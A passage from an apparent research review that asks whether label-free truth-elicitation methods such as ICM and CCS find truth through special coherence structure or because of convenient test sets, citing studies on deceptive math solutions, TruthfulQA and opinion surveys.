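Low-density separation is a better candidate. He et al. trace rewards for confidence back to this principle, and mutual predictability also favours labels the model is sure about. Shrivastava et al. tested a probe based on the same idea as ICM. It performed about as well as CCS and often came close to a probe trained with labels. They explain that both methods push scores away from the boundary between the classes, so the probe probably depends on truth being prominent, as CCS does.

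ICM also has an anchor that CCS lacks, the words "True" and "False" in its prompt. These words partly replace the labels used in the classical theorems, which is probably why examples with random labels help so much.

### Special structure or convenient tests?

Label-free methods may reach high accuracy because true claims support one another in a way that false claims need not, so a method that searches for coherence will tend to find truth. Alternatively, correctness may just be the most salient feature of the usual test sets, and the model is prompted to look for it.

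Qiu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for special structure. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and solutions designed to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored the solutions in groups of about five related problems. The model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions individually, but the probability of the honest solutions rose more when it read them together.

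This result is striking if it holds up, because the judge was far too weak to check the mathematics. But the measure subtracts each solution's log-probability when read alone, which was higher for the deceptive solutions. Suppose an honest group and a deceptive group each have a joint log-probability of −1,000, but their separate log-probabilities sum to −1,100 and −1,050. The honest group then scores 100 and the deceptive group only 50, although the two are equally coherent. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how predictable the deceptive solutions were on their own.

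ICM mostly avoided the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which also seems to favour special structure. But these misconceptions are famous, and many texts mention them to correct them, so a model that predicted what a well-informed writer would say would do equally well.

ICM's results on the blog-post task show that it is not limited to what human judges can see. But Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% accuracy on the same task using a prompt with no examples, so most of the ability was available without any search.

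ICM also works on opinions, which is the clearest evidence against truth being special. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) asked a model to label survey answers as a particular country or political group would, and used those labels as examples in a prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on questions about national opinion, compared with 71.2% for real survey answers. On American political questions, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The same procedure recovered the views of both Democrats and Republicans, which often conflict and so cannot both be true.

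Mahbub and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones. ICM's labels did about eight percentage points better on both surveys. The survey results suggest that any well-defined point of view is coherent enough for ICM, so the similar advantage Wen and colleagues found on their own tasks may not come from a coherence specific to truth. ICM gave no significant gain for political independents, who have less of a shared outlook, or for Nigeria and Russia, and it did worse than a plain prompt for Brazil.

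The prompt does not always determine which point of view the search finds, so naming truth in it is not enough. Canavan and colleagues' results on LIAR show this, since bootstrapping failed there along with most other methods. Its success on the news comments suggests only that methods that work through predictions may respond better to instructions. Canavan and colleagues did not include ICM in these tests because bootstrapping gives labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

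The evidence therefore mostly favours the second explanation. Canavan and colleagues point out that the usual test sets have no feature more salient than truth, equal numbers of true and false examples, and a definite answer to every question. Shrivastava and colleagues make the same point about their own high scores. They see no strong reason to expect these methods to reveal superhuman knowledge where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong.
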